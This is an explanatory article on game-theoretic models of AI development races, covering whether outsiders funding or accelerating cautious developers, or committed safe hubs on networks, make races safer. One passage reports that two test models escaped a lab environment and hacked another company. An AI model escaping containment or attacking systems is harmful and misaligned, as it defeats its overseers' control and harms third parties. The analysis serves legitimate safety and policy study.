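# Can outsiders make an AI race safer by funding or speeding up cautious developers?

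## What is external interference in an AI race?

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to be first to develop a powerful artificial intelligence system. Safety work takes money and time, so a developer that skips it moves faster. External interference is action by a party outside the race, such as a government, an international agency or a foundation, that changes how much some developers earn or how fast they move. Researchers have simulated outsiders helping cautious developers, meaning those that follow safety precautions, either by paying them or by speeding them up.

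Suppose two companies finish training comparable models in the same week. One spends four months checking whether its model will help people break into computers and whether it stops when an operator tells it to. The other skips these tests, releases its model immediately, and has four months of sales before the careful company has a product. If nothing goes wrong with the untested model, the careful company's managers will find it hard to justify the same delay next time. Now suppose a foundation wants the careful company to come out ahead. It can't order either company to test its models, but it has money, and perhaps computing time or research results, to share.

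### Funding and acceleration

Funding is outside money for a cautious developer. Acceleration is outside help that lets a cautious developer progress faster, such as knowledge it would otherwise have to work out for itself. In practice the two overlap, since a company can spend a grant on computing power.

In the simulations both words have a narrower meaning. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *AI Development Race Can Be Mediated on Heterogeneous Networks*, put simulated developers on a network, let them compete with their neighbours, and let them copy neighbours who did better. Among them they planted some committed safe developers, which stay safe whatever they earn. (The authors call these "zealots" or "pathological players", terms they take from earlier work on stubborn minorities.) Then they interfered:

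- To fund a committed safe developer, they added 10,000,000 points to its score, an amount so large that its neighbours would always imitate it.
- To accelerate one, they added sB/W points, where B is the prize for winning the race, W is the number of rounds of work the race takes, and s is a speed, which they set to 2. With their prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, that comes to 200 points.

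So the funded developer received 50,000 times as much as the accelerated one. Acceleration was a moderate payment that raised a developer's score by roughly what it would earn moving at double speed. The paper doesn't describe the accelerated developer overtaking anybody, or any matching loss for the unsafe neighbour it was racing against. This matters when applying the results to real companies, because a real company that speeds up takes customers from others.

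Here, "accelerating rivals" means helping the cautious competitors of unsafe developers, who may be anywhere in the field, including in front. This differs from helping whoever is behind in order to keep the race close. A laggard that skips its safety tests gets nothing, and helping it would only add another fast and careless competitor.

Fines, bans and common rules, unlike funding and acceleration, need someone with the authority to compel developers. A fine changes what a developer earns, so it counts as interference in the broad sense, but it takes money from the unsafe developer and gives none to the cautious one. A ban removes the unsafe option. A common rule limits every developer's speed at once, so nobody loses ground by obeying it. Outsiders who fund or speed up a cautious developer leave the unsafe one free to carry on as before, and hope it will change course once caution looks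 more profitable.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019), in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, point to treaties on climate change, fisheries and timber, where the sovereignty of the parties has made compliance hard to monitor and harder to enforce. They expect the same trouble with any agreement on AI safety, so they turn to incentives. Some of these come from other developers, who might refuse to share knowledge with a team that ignores precautions, or might even attack its computers. Others come from institutions with budgets, such as the United Nations, the European Union, the World Trade Organization and the OECD. They also suggest that compliant teams could receive knowledge and experience from others "and thus move faster along in the development race", which amounts to acceleration. Incentives still require monitoring, because a funder has to find out which developers are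 cautious before it can pay them, and every developer will claim to be.

### Two games that developers might be playing

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which the result of a choice depends on what others choose. A developer's payoff is a single number that combines the value of its sales and its chance at the prize, minus the cost of safety work and expected losses from accidents. The payoffs below are invented, and each entry is the payoff to a developer that makes the choice in its row.

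| | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 6 | 3 |

If the competitor is safe, skipping precautions earns 6 and keeping them earns 4. If the competitor is unsafe, skipping them earns 3 and keeping them earns nothing. Either way, a developer earns more by skipping them, so both do and earn 3 each, although both would have earned 4 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both being unsafe is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither developer can do better by changing its own choice alone.

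Now suppose unsafe development becomes riskier, so that an unsafe developer keeps on average only half of what it earned before:

| | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 1.5 |

A developer now does better by being safe if its competitor is safe, with a payoff of 4 rather than 3, but still does better by being unsafe if its competitor is unsafe, with 1.5 rather than 0. This makes the race a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, one where both developers are safe and one where both are unsafe. In either equilibrium, neither developer gains by switching on its own.

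Which outcome to expect depends on what each developer believes the other will do. Everyone is better off if both are safe, but a developer that takes precautions risks losing out to a competitor that skips them. If a developer thinks its competitor is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it earns 2 on average by being safe and 2.25 by skipping precautions. Skipping precautions is therefore the risk-dominant choice, meaning the one that does better at even odds. Safety becomes the better choice only if the developer is more than 60% confident that its competitor will be safe.

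These games differ in how large a bonus a funder must offer and for how long. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of more than 3 points for every safe developer will make everyone careful, but the funder must keep paying it indefinitely, because skipping precautions becomes the better choice again once the bonus stops. In the coordination game, if half the developers are safe to begin with, a bonus of a little over 0.25 points makes safety the better choice. Once more than 60% of developers are safe, the funder can stop paying and they will stay safe. Real races may resemble either game, depending on how likely a disaster is and how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions.

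### Developers that copy

The reasoning so far assumes that developers know the payoffs and think them through. Evolutionary game theory drops that assumption. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) recounts that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price started the field in 1973 with a mathematical treatment of contests between animals. In their theory, payoffs represent fitness, so animals with more successful behaviour leave more offspring. How successful a behaviour is depends on how many others share it. When the theory is applied to companies, copying replaces reproduction. Each simulated developer is either safe or unsafe, and from time to time it looks at another developer and may switch to that developer's behaviour.

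In the simulations of Cimpeanu and colleagues, the computer picks a developer A at random, with total score f_A, and then picks one of its neighbours B, with total score f_B. Developer A copies B with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta (f_A - f_B)}}$$

where β says how much scores count. If β is zero, scores count for nothing and A copies B half the time. As β grows, A comes closer and closer to always copying a richer neighbour and never copying a poorer one.

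In the prisoner's dilemma above, if half the developers are safe and everyone competes with everyone, a safe developer averages 2 points and an unsafe one 4.5. With β = 1, a safe developer that looks at an unsafe one copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.5)), or about 92%. An unsafe developer that looks at a safe one copies it about 8% of the time, so safety soon becomes rare. If an outsider gives one safe developer a bonus of 5 points, that developer has 7, and an unsafe neighbour that looks at it copies it about 92% of the time. A bonus of 10,000,000 points raises that probability to practically 100%.

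The researchers set β to 1, which is severe for payoffs on their scale. Two safe developers that split a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds each get 50 points a round from the prize alone, so payoff gaps of ten points or more arise easily, and a gap of ten gives a 99.995% chance that the lower scorer copies the higher one. Cimpeanu and colleagues defend the choice by citing earlier models and laboratory experiments in which people played similar games. That is some evidence about people, but little about the boards of AI companies.

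The funder makes safe developers rich rather than paying unsafe ones to reform, and relies on their neighbours to credit safety for that wealth. In the simulation, a developer that copies a rich, safe neighbour always becomes safe, because being safe or unsafe is the only thing it can copy. A real competitor that sees a careful company prosper on a foundation's money might instead look for a foundation to fund it.

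### Where the question came from

The simulations came out of a project that an outsider funded to try to make the race safer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded the grant in 2018, in its second round of AI safety grants, to The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University in England. The institute gives the amount as 224,747 US dollars in *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023). Teesside University dates the project from November 2018 to July 2021 and lists partners in Lisbon and Brussels. Han proposed to compare rewards with punishments, and incentives from competitors with incentives from institutions, and to find ones that work "without undue restrictions that would slow down development".

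The 2019 paper by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts set out the plan. The preprint on networks followed in 2020, and *Scientific Reports* published a revised version in February 2022 as *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues). Both versions mostly examine whether a race becomes safer when some developers have many more competitors than others. Funding and acceleration were an extra experiment. The preprint covers them in a paragraph near the end of the results, which describes the experiment as "an initial step", and in another in the supplement, on whether "a government or regulatory agency" could usefully step in. The journal version puts the experiment's results in the supplement.

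Han has since described interference more generally. The outsider is a decision maker "who is not part of the system", such as the United Nations intervening in a political conflict or the World Wildlife Fund intervening in an ecosystem. He defines an interference scheme as a series of decisions about which players to invest in, aimed at getting the most good behaviour for the least money. The 2020 experiment was cruder, because the researchers chose the recipients in advance from among the best-connected developers and did not try to keep the cost down.

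### Why the question is live in late 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a lab environment and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). The signatories write that AI progress may outrun our ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This situation is very close to a prisoner's dilemma. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing the whole frontier, which would make a common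 rule possible. They don't ask anyone to fund or speed up the careful companies. But governments would have to agree on a common rule, and the signatories say the technical means to carry it out don't exist yet. A foundation or a single government could back a cautious developer without waiting for either, so it would be useful to know whether that makes the race safer.

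## When does a race need outside interference at all?

Some races need no outside interference. If skipping precautions is dangerous enough to the developer that skips them, careful developers do better and the rest copy them. If skipping precautions is nearly harmless, all the developers may earn more without them. Outsiders have a problem to fix only between these extremes, where all the developers would do better if they all took precautions, but copying the most successful developers still leads them to skip precautions.

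*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) calculates how wide that middle range is, and the simulations of funding and acceleration use its model. Most of the derivations, and a call for "external interference" in some races, had already appeared in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, a 2019 preprint by Han, Pereira and colleagues.

### The rules of the race

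Two developers race to complete W rounds of work. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves s times as fast, so it finishes after W/s rounds. The first to finish wins the prize B, and developers that finish together split it.

Along the way both sell products. The market is worth b per round, and they share it in proportion to their speeds, so a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets b/(s + 1) and its competitor gets sb/(s + 1). In each round there is also a probability p_fo that someone exposes an unsafe developer. Customers then refuse its product for that round, and a competitor that nobody has exposed takes the whole market. One round therefore pays:

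| | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) b/(s + 1) + p_fo b − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_fo) sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) b/2 |

The bottom right entry combines two cases. With probability (1 − p_fo)², both unsafe developers escape exposure and get b/2 each. With probability p_fo(1 − p_fo), a given developer escapes while its competitor is exposed, and the developer that escapes gets all of b.

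Most of the analysis uses b = 4 and c = 1, often with s = 1.5. With these values, if nobody ever exposes unsafe developers, a safe developer earns 1 per round against a safe competitor and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe competitor and 2 against an unsafe one, so skipping precautions always earns more within a single round. The deterrent is the risk of a disaster at the end of the race. A developer that has skipped every precaution loses everything it has earned, including the prize, with probability p_r. One that skipped them half the time runs half that risk.

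Write r with two letters for the entries of the round table, so that r_SU is what a safe developer earns in a round against an unsafe one. The average payoff per round over the whole race is then:

| | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/2W + r_SS | r_SU |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + r_US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + r_UU) |

### When the prize is near

Take a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds. Spread over the race, the prize is worth 100 a round, against a market worth 4, so b and c make little difference and can drop out. This is an early race. With s = 1.5 the table becomes:

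| | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 150(1 − p_r) | 75(1 − p_r) |

An unsafe developer that beats a safe one collects 10,000 points in about 67 rounds, which is 150 a round if no disaster strikes. Two unsafe developers also take about 67 rounds but split the prize, so each gets 75 a round.

Safety is collectively better when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. (The authors count only the developers' own payoffs here, and leave out customers and bystanders.) In general that means

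$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\frac{sB}{2W}, \quad\text{or}\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

With s = 1.5 the boundary is 0.33.

Whether developers who copy each other will become safe is a separate matter, because an unsafe developer does so well against a safe one. Suppose half the population is safe. A safe developer averages half of 50 + 0, and an unsafe one averages half of (150 + 75)(1 − p_r). Safety earns more only when

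$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W}+\frac{sB}{2W}\right), \quad\text{or}\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

This is the condition for safety to be risk-dominant. In a large population, it is also the condition for one safe developer to be more likely to convert an unsafe population than one unsafe developer is to convert a safe one. This second property is what "evolution selects safety" means in the paper. With s = 1.5, the condition holds only if the risk is above 0.78.

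The dilemma zone therefore runs from 0.33 to 0.78. Including b and c, with no exposure, moves its ends only to 0.338 and 0.775. At a risk of 0.5, in the middle of the zone, two safe developers earn 50 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 37.5 each, but an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 75. Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers that copied each other and occasionally switched strategy at random. At a risk of 0.75, just inside the zone, the population spent 81% of its time unsafe, while at 0.9 it spent almost none.

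Below 0.33, all developers skip precautions and earn more than they would if they all took them. An outsider therefore has nothing to correct, at least if only the developers' own earnings count.

### Permanent help or a temporary push

The next boundary is a further derivation from their table and not a result that Han and colleagues report. Suppose every developer is already safe, and one considers defecting. It earns 50 by staying safe and 150(1 − p_r) by switching, so it stays if

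$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\frac{sB}{W}, \quad\text{or}\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{2s}$$

With s = 1.5 this boundary is 0.67, and it cuts the dilemma zone in two.

| Risk of disaster | Best for the developers together | Kind of game | Help needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | All unsafe | No dilemma | None |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | All safe | Prisoner's dilemma | Permanent |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | All safe | Coordination game in which copying favours unsafe | A temporary push |
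| Above 0.78 | All safe | Coordination game in which copying favours safe | None if half are already safe |

The two games with invented payoffs in the opening section are this race at risks of 0.5 and 0.75, with every payoff divided by 12.5. At a risk of 0.75, the funder can withdraw once more than 60% of developers are safe. That share depends heavily on the risk, and at 0.7 the funder has to stay until 82% are safe.

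Outside interference could still help when the risk is above 0.78, even though developers in the simulations eventually become safe without it. If every developer is unsafe, one that becomes safe on its own wins nothing, even at a risk of 0.9, while the others still average 7.5 a round. Being safe becomes the better choice only once about 18% of developers are safe. The simulated population eventually reaches that share by chance, because its hundred developers go on copying and experimenting indefinitely. A handful of companies in a single race may not have the time, so an outsider could do some good by getting two of them to become safe together.

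A larger field makes the dilemma much worse. With N developers in the same race, Han and colleagues found that safety is still collectively better above 1 − 1/s, but that imitation selects it only above

$$1-\frac{1}{N H_N s}, \qquad H_N = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$$

With five developers and s = 1.5, this comes to 0.94, so the dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94. One unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger field is more likely to contain one. The boundary for permanent help also moves, because a developer who alone defects from an all-safe field wins the whole prize instead of a fifth of it. All-safe therefore holds without help only above 1 − 1/(5s), or 0.87. A funder facing five competitors should expect to pay for longer than a funder facing two.

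### What the dilemma zone rests on

The lower end of the dilemma zone, a risk of one third, comes from counting payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers split the same 10,000 points as two safe ones, but they finish in 67 rounds, so each gets 75 points a round instead of 50. Counting this way is right if they can go straight on to another race of the same value, but not if there is only one prize and it will still be there later. Counted per race, two safe developers get 5,000 each and two unsafe ones get 5,000(1 − p_r), so caution is collectively better at any risk above zero. Imitation would then select caution when the risk is above 0.67, whatever the speed advantage. If powerful AI is a one-time prize, the claim that everybody gains from recklessness at risks below a third therefore doesn't apply, and the dilemma zone runs from 0 to 0.67.

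The upper end of the dilemma zone depends on the winner taking everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, criticises race models for largely assuming this, since advanced AI may support several coexisting products. If the slower developer still gets a quarter of the prize, a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 25 a round instead of nothing, and the unsafe one earns 112.5(1 − p_r) instead of 150(1 − p_r). The dilemma zone then shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.60, and all-safe holds by itself from 0.56. The review also criticises the models for leaving out the social setting, such as what users expect and how closely regulators are watching.

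In the 2020 model, a disaster also harms only the developer that took the risk. Outside interference may still be needed when a disaster would ruin every developer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-maximising firms that share this danger. Each can choose any speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Restraint can be an equilibrium in this model, but so can both firms racing at full speed, even when safety research advances almost as fast as development does at that speed.

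### When the prize is distant

Now let the race take a million rounds. The prize of 10,000 is worth a hundredth of a point per round, and developers live on what they sell. In this late race B drops out of the table and b and c stay. Safety is collectively better when r_SS > (1 − p_r) r_UU, which gives

$$p_r > 1-\frac{b-2c}{b(1-p_{fo}^2)}$$

and imitation selects it when r_SS + r_SU > (1 − p_r)(r_US + r_UU). For this second boundary Cimpeanu and colleagues print (4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)) / (b(1 + 3s)), which doesn't contain p_fo at all. It is correct only if nobody ever exposes an unsafe developer. They also print both late-race inequalities with the sign the wrong way round. Working from the payoff table instead, with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, gives:

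| Chance of exposure per round (p_fo) | Safety is collectively better above | Imitation selects safety above | Where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | Too little safety from 0.50 to 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Too little safety from 0.49 to 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | Too much safety from 0.34 to 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | any risk | Too much safety below 0.22 |

Without exposure, the late race has an ordinary dilemma zone, but a narrower one. Once the chance of exposure passes about 0.18, the problem reverses, and developers take precautions even at risks so low that they would all earn more by skipping them. From about 0.49 upwards, copying leads them to take precautions at every level of risk.

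To see how too much safety comes about, take p_fo = 0.6 and a risk of 0.1:

| | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 2.04 |
| Unsafe | 0.86 | 1.15 |

A developer earns more by being safe whatever its competitor does, because a safe developer collects the whole market each time someone exposes an unsafe competitor. All developers therefore take precautions and earn 1 each, although they would each have earned 1.15 if all had skipped them. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking precautions is the equivalent of defecting. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that intervention in this region should encourage risky innovation rather than compliance. A foundation that funded cautious developers here would be paying for precautions they already take.

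That conclusion is weaker than the algebra suggests. The extra 0.15 goes to the developers, and the sum leaves out anyone an unsafe product harms along the way. The model also has only one disaster, which comes at the very end, after a million rounds of sales, and wipes out all past income. Han and colleagues admit that smaller disasters might come earlier. The more useful lesson is that exposure acts on unsafe developers directly. In a slow race, a one-in-two chance of exposure per round achieves everything a funder could hope to achieve. In an early race it has almost no effect, since an unsafe developer that loses a few rounds of sales still wins the prize.

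### Developers that respond to each other

So far, each developer has been either always safe or always unsafe. A real company watches its competitors and might be careful only as long as they are. Game theorists have known for decades that such reciprocity can keep people cooperating in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. If it also worked in an AI race, outside interference would be unnecessary. Han and colleagues tested this with a conditionally safe strategy, which starts safe and then copies what its competitor did in the previous round.

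This changes nothing in an early race. At s = 1.5, the conditional developer completes one unit of work in the first round while its unsafe competitor completes one and a half. From the second round both move at the same speed, so the conditional developer finishes half a unit behind and gets none of the prize. Its boundary is therefore the same 1 − 1/(3s). Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) found the same result in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* and took it as the reason to study rewards and punishments. But the result holds only if a lead of half a unit of work out of a hundred decides who gets the whole prize.

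In a late race losing the first round costs almost nothing, and reciprocity works. The preprint derives that imitation favours conditional safety over unsafe development when

$$p_r > \frac12-\frac{b-2c}{2b(1-p_{fo}^2)}$$

With no chance of exposure, the boundary is 0.25, compared with 0.64 for developers that stay safe whatever happens. Part of this improvement is an artefact of the payoff table, which applies the risk of disaster only to the winner. A conditional developer facing an unsafe one therefore keeps all its earnings, even though it skips precautions in nearly every round. If it ran the same risk as its competitor, the boundary would be 0.50, the point at which safety becomes collectively better. The same correction makes these two boundaries coincide at any chance of exposure. Even with the correction, reciprocity closes the dilemma zone of a slow race without a funder or an inspector,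 provided that developers can see what their competitors are doing.

People don't follow these boundaries closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants to play a short version of the race, with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. A game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who was ahead when it stopped won 100 points. A player who had always been unsafe and who won or tied then lost everything with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 27 each at the 60% risk and 7 at the 90% risk. With these payoffs, and with players who never change course, imitation starts to favour safety at a risk of about 66%, so the 90% group should have been visibly more careful than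 the 60% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that higher risk would bring more safety, but they found no difference between these two groups.

The opponent's last choice did predict unsafe play. In the study's fullest regression, which covers the decisions of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but that effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main prediction had failed, so a second experiment is needed to confirm them.

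To explain them, Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies its competitor. In their evolutionary model, always-unsafe does best at a 10% risk, this aggressive copier at 60%, and the conditionally safe strategy at 90%. The aggressive copier never loses the first round, so it avoids the deficit that ruins a developer that starts safe. But when two aggressive copiers meet, they keep copying each other's unsafe moves until the race ends. A population of them looks exactly like one that doesn't care about safety, even though any one of them would become safe if its competitor did. Paying such a developer to make one safe move could therefore be worth much more to a funder than paying for the same move from a developer that ignores its competitors.

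Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play this game as well. The seven models they tested followed no common strategy. They recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race and calculating expected payoffs. Their choices are a weak guide to what a developer would do.

### Telling which race it is

In a summary of their work for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) advise regulators to find out how long each AI race is likely to last, and to worry most about those that will end soonest. A round has no fixed length in the model, so an estimate in years can't be converted into W, the number of rounds. The ratio between the prize and current income is easier to apply. With the earlier values, a 0.6 chance of exposure and a 0.5 risk of disaster, copying alone makes developers safe if the prize divided by the number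 of rounds left is worth less than about 3 points, or roughly three quarters of the market of 4 that they share in each round. If it is worth more, they need outside help. A company that sells a great deal today and has only a vague hope of a decisive breakthrough is in the late race, while one that loses money every year because it expects to win the prize is in the early race.

Opinions about whether AI is an early or a late race have shifted quickly. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, wrote that an AI able to do anything humans do would probably take very long to build, which would make the contest a late race. The employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 described an early one. Developers act on what they believe about the prize, and *To Regulate or Not* points out that belief in a race can create one, even if there was none at first. Han and colleagues warn that announcing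 that human-level AI is imminent may speed up development and reduce precautions.

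## Can a few well-connected developers make the rest cautious?

In simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, a few well-connected developers that never skip precautions can make most of the others cautious. This works only if some developers have far more competitors than the rest, and if each extra competitor gives a developer another chance to win a full prize. Neither condition fits the leading AI companies well.

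The boundaries in the previous section assume that every developer competes with every other and can copy any of them. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead let each developer race against and copy only the developers it is linked to, and add up its earnings from all its races.

### Four networks

| Network | Developers | Links per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph (everyone competes with everyone) | 100 | 99 |
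| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 |
| Scale-free network with low clustering | 1,000 | 4 on average |
| Scale-free network with high clustering | 1,000 | 4 on average |

In a scale-free network, most developers have very few links, while a few developers, called hubs, have a great many. The researchers grew two kinds of these networks by adding one developer at a time. In the first kind, each newcomer links to two existing developers and favours those that already have many links. In the second, each newcomer links to both ends of a randomly chosen existing link. This gives the network high clustering, meaning that a developer's competitors often compete with each other too. The standard formulas for such networks imply that about half the developers have only two links, while the largest hub has around 60.

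Each developer started out safe or unsafe at random. The researchers made ten networks of each scale-free type and ran the simulation 25 times on each network, for 10,000 generations. In each generation, every developer got, on average, one chance to copy a neighbour.

Developers on the lattice behaved much like those on the complete graph, whether each competed with four neighbours or eight. Both scale-free networks had much less unsafe development across most of the early race, and the clustered one had the least. The dilemma zone shrank, but hubs didn't improve the outcome towards its lower end, where the risk of disaster is small.

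### Why hubs help and lattices don't

The payoffs explain most of this. In the early race from the previous section, at a risk of 0.5, a safe developer earns 50 a round against a safe competitor and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 75 against a safe competitor and 37.5 against an unsafe one.

On a lattice, safe developers survive only in clusters, where they mostly race each other. A safe developer on the straight edge of a cluster has three safe neighbours and one unsafe neighbour, and earns 150. The unsafe developer across the edge has one safe neighbour and three unsafe ones, and earns 187.5, so the safe developer copies it and the cluster shrinks. A straight edge holds only at risks above 0.6. The corners of a square cluster hold only above about 0.73, because a corner developer has just two safe neighbours. Above 0.78, safe development wins even on a complete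 graph, so the lattice can help only in a narrow range of risks below that. Cimpeanu and colleagues saw a little extra safe development in that range.

In another example, two hubs have 40 links each, including one to each other. One hub is safe, the other is unsafe, and half of each hub's neighbours are safe. At first the unsafe hub earns about 2,250 points, against 1,000 for the safe one. Most of the neighbours have only two or three links, which earn them a couple of hundred points at most, so they copy whichever hub they are linked to. The safe hub then earns 1,950 points. The unsafe hub drops to about 1,540, because its neighbours now skip precautions too and it no longer beats them to the prize. If the unsafe hub then compares itself with the safe one, it will copy it.

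The timing favours safety. A neighbour with two links looks at its hub half the time, while each hub looks at the other only one time in 40, so the neighbours usually change first. By the time the hubs compare scores, everyone in one neighbourhood is safe and everyone in the other is unsafe. The safe hub scores higher at any risk above about a third, which is the lower end of the dilemma zone. Real networks of this kind are more complicated than two hubs with neighbours that follow them, which is presumably why the simulated dilemma zone shrinks rather than disappears.

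All of this depends on adding up each developer's scores across its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of links, the scale-free networks behaved much like the lattice, with only a slight improvement in the early dilemma zone. With averaging, a safe hub with 39 safe neighbours out of 40 scores 48.75. An unsafe neighbour with one safe and one unsafe competitor scores 56.25, so the hub copies the neighbour.

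Whether to add or average depends on the prize. Adding suits a company that competes in 40 separate markets and could win all of them. If the prize is a single breakthrough, a company can win it only once, however many competitors it has, so averaging is more accurate. The paper justifies averaging differently, as a cost of maintaining links, and treats it as a side check, but it may well be the better model for the race that most worries people.

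Hubs have a different effect in the late race. When customers often find out who skips precautions, the main problem on a complete graph is too much safety. On the scale-free networks more developers skip precautions, which is better for the developers at very low risks, but some still skip them at risks where all would earn more by being safe. With a 0.6 chance of exposure and a risk of 0.1, for example, an unsafe hub with 40 unsafe neighbours earns about 46 points a round, while a neighbour with two links that turns safe earns about 4. The neighbour earns more per race, but the hub never copies it because the hub is in more races and so earns more in total.

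### Planting committed safe developers

Starting with the hubs makes sense if other developers copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues converted the best-connected 10% of developers into committed safe ones, starting with the most connected and working down. They define a hub as a developer with at least a third as many links as the largest. If the largest has an estimated 60 links, about a dozen of 1,000 developers are hubs, and the rest of the top 100 have as few as about seven links.

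In the early race at a risk of 0.5, safety rose sharply as they converted the hubs. It rose less as they moved on to the best-connected developers below the hubs, and soon levelled off. The effect was stronger on the clustered network. When they reversed the order, starting with the least connected of the same hundred and finishing with the largest hub, the steep early rise disappeared. Since both orders end with the same hundred developers, the difference must come from who commits first. A few dozen moderately connected developers evidently don't raise safety as much as a few hubs do.

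At a risk of 0.1, where all the developers would earn more by skipping precautions, the same conversions reduced unsafe development much more gradually. This fits the comparison between hubs, since an all-unsafe neighbourhood earns 67.5 per link and an all-safe one only 50. A committed hub therefore leads its own neighbours to take precautions but doesn't win over other hubs of the same size.

The paper argues from this contrast that, although nobody knows the risk of disaster, a few committed hubs do a lot of good if the risk is moderate and little damage if it is low. The argument is good for the early race but fails in the late race. There, a single committed developer in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, both at a risk of 0.3, where safety is better for the developers, and at 0.1, where it is worse.

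One committed hub is enough because it earns far more than its neighbours late in the race. With 60 links, it earns at least 60 points a round if all its neighbours are safe, and about twice that if they are unsafe. An unsafe neighbour with two links earns little more than 2, so it is likely to copy the hub. An unsafe hub with 50 links is also likely to copy it, since it earns about 58 at most when its own neighbours are unsafe. At a risk of 0.1, the resulting loss is modest, about 13% of the developers' income, not counting any benefit to the public. Cimpeanu and colleagues think that developers able to respond to each other might avoid this loss.

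In the experiment, the researchers made the largest developers safe by assumption, and they present the result as a lesson about whom to regulate. A foundation can't force a company to be safe, so it would have to persuade the best-connected company to commit to safety, or find a company that is already committed and help it become well connected. The researchers suggest that an outsider could also change the links between developers, or change what developers can learn about each other, but they leave both ideas to later work.

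### How many does it take without hubs?

Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed committed safe developers on the complete graph, where all developers are equally well connected. They made 10% of the population committed, measured only the other 90%, and found very little effect.

The effect of committed cooperators depends heavily on the type of game. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, studied several games using the same copying rule. In a coordination game where everyone met everyone, the tipping point was about 15% committed. Almost nobody else cooperated below that level, and everybody did above it. In the prisoner's dilemma there was no tipping point, and committed cooperators had little effect. In hawk–dove, where the best reply to a cooperator is to exploit it, adding committed cooperators made the others cooperate less.

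On a complete graph, where every developer is connected to every other, committed developers could lead the rest to choose safety only at risks above 0.67, because only then is the early race a coordination game. At a risk of 0.75, safety becomes the better choice once more than 60% of developers are safe. If half of the uncommitted developers start out safe, the committed ones would have to make up more than 20% of the field. If none do, the committed ones would have to make up more than 60%. At a risk of 0.5, no number of committed developers would make safety the better choice for the rest.

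Cardillo and Masuda also tried networks of 1,000 players with six links on average. On scale-free networks, they did find a tipping point in the prisoner's dilemma, but only when more than 25% of the players were committed, far more than the few hubs in the AI race simulations. Much of the gap is probably because Cardillo and Masuda placed their committed players at random and started everyone else as a defector. They note that choosing well-placed players can lower the number needed. Like Cimpeanu and colleagues, they also found that averaging scores over links changes the result on scale-free networks.

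The outcome also depends on how closely developers copy success. In Cardillo and Masuda's equations for a very large population, the tipping point in the coordination game is 0.4 committed players for every ordinary one when copying follows payoffs fairly closely, but 0.08 when copying is ten times less sensitive to payoffs. Cimpeanu and colleagues similarly suggest that committed developers on the complete graph would have an effect only if β, the number that sets how much scores count, were much lower.

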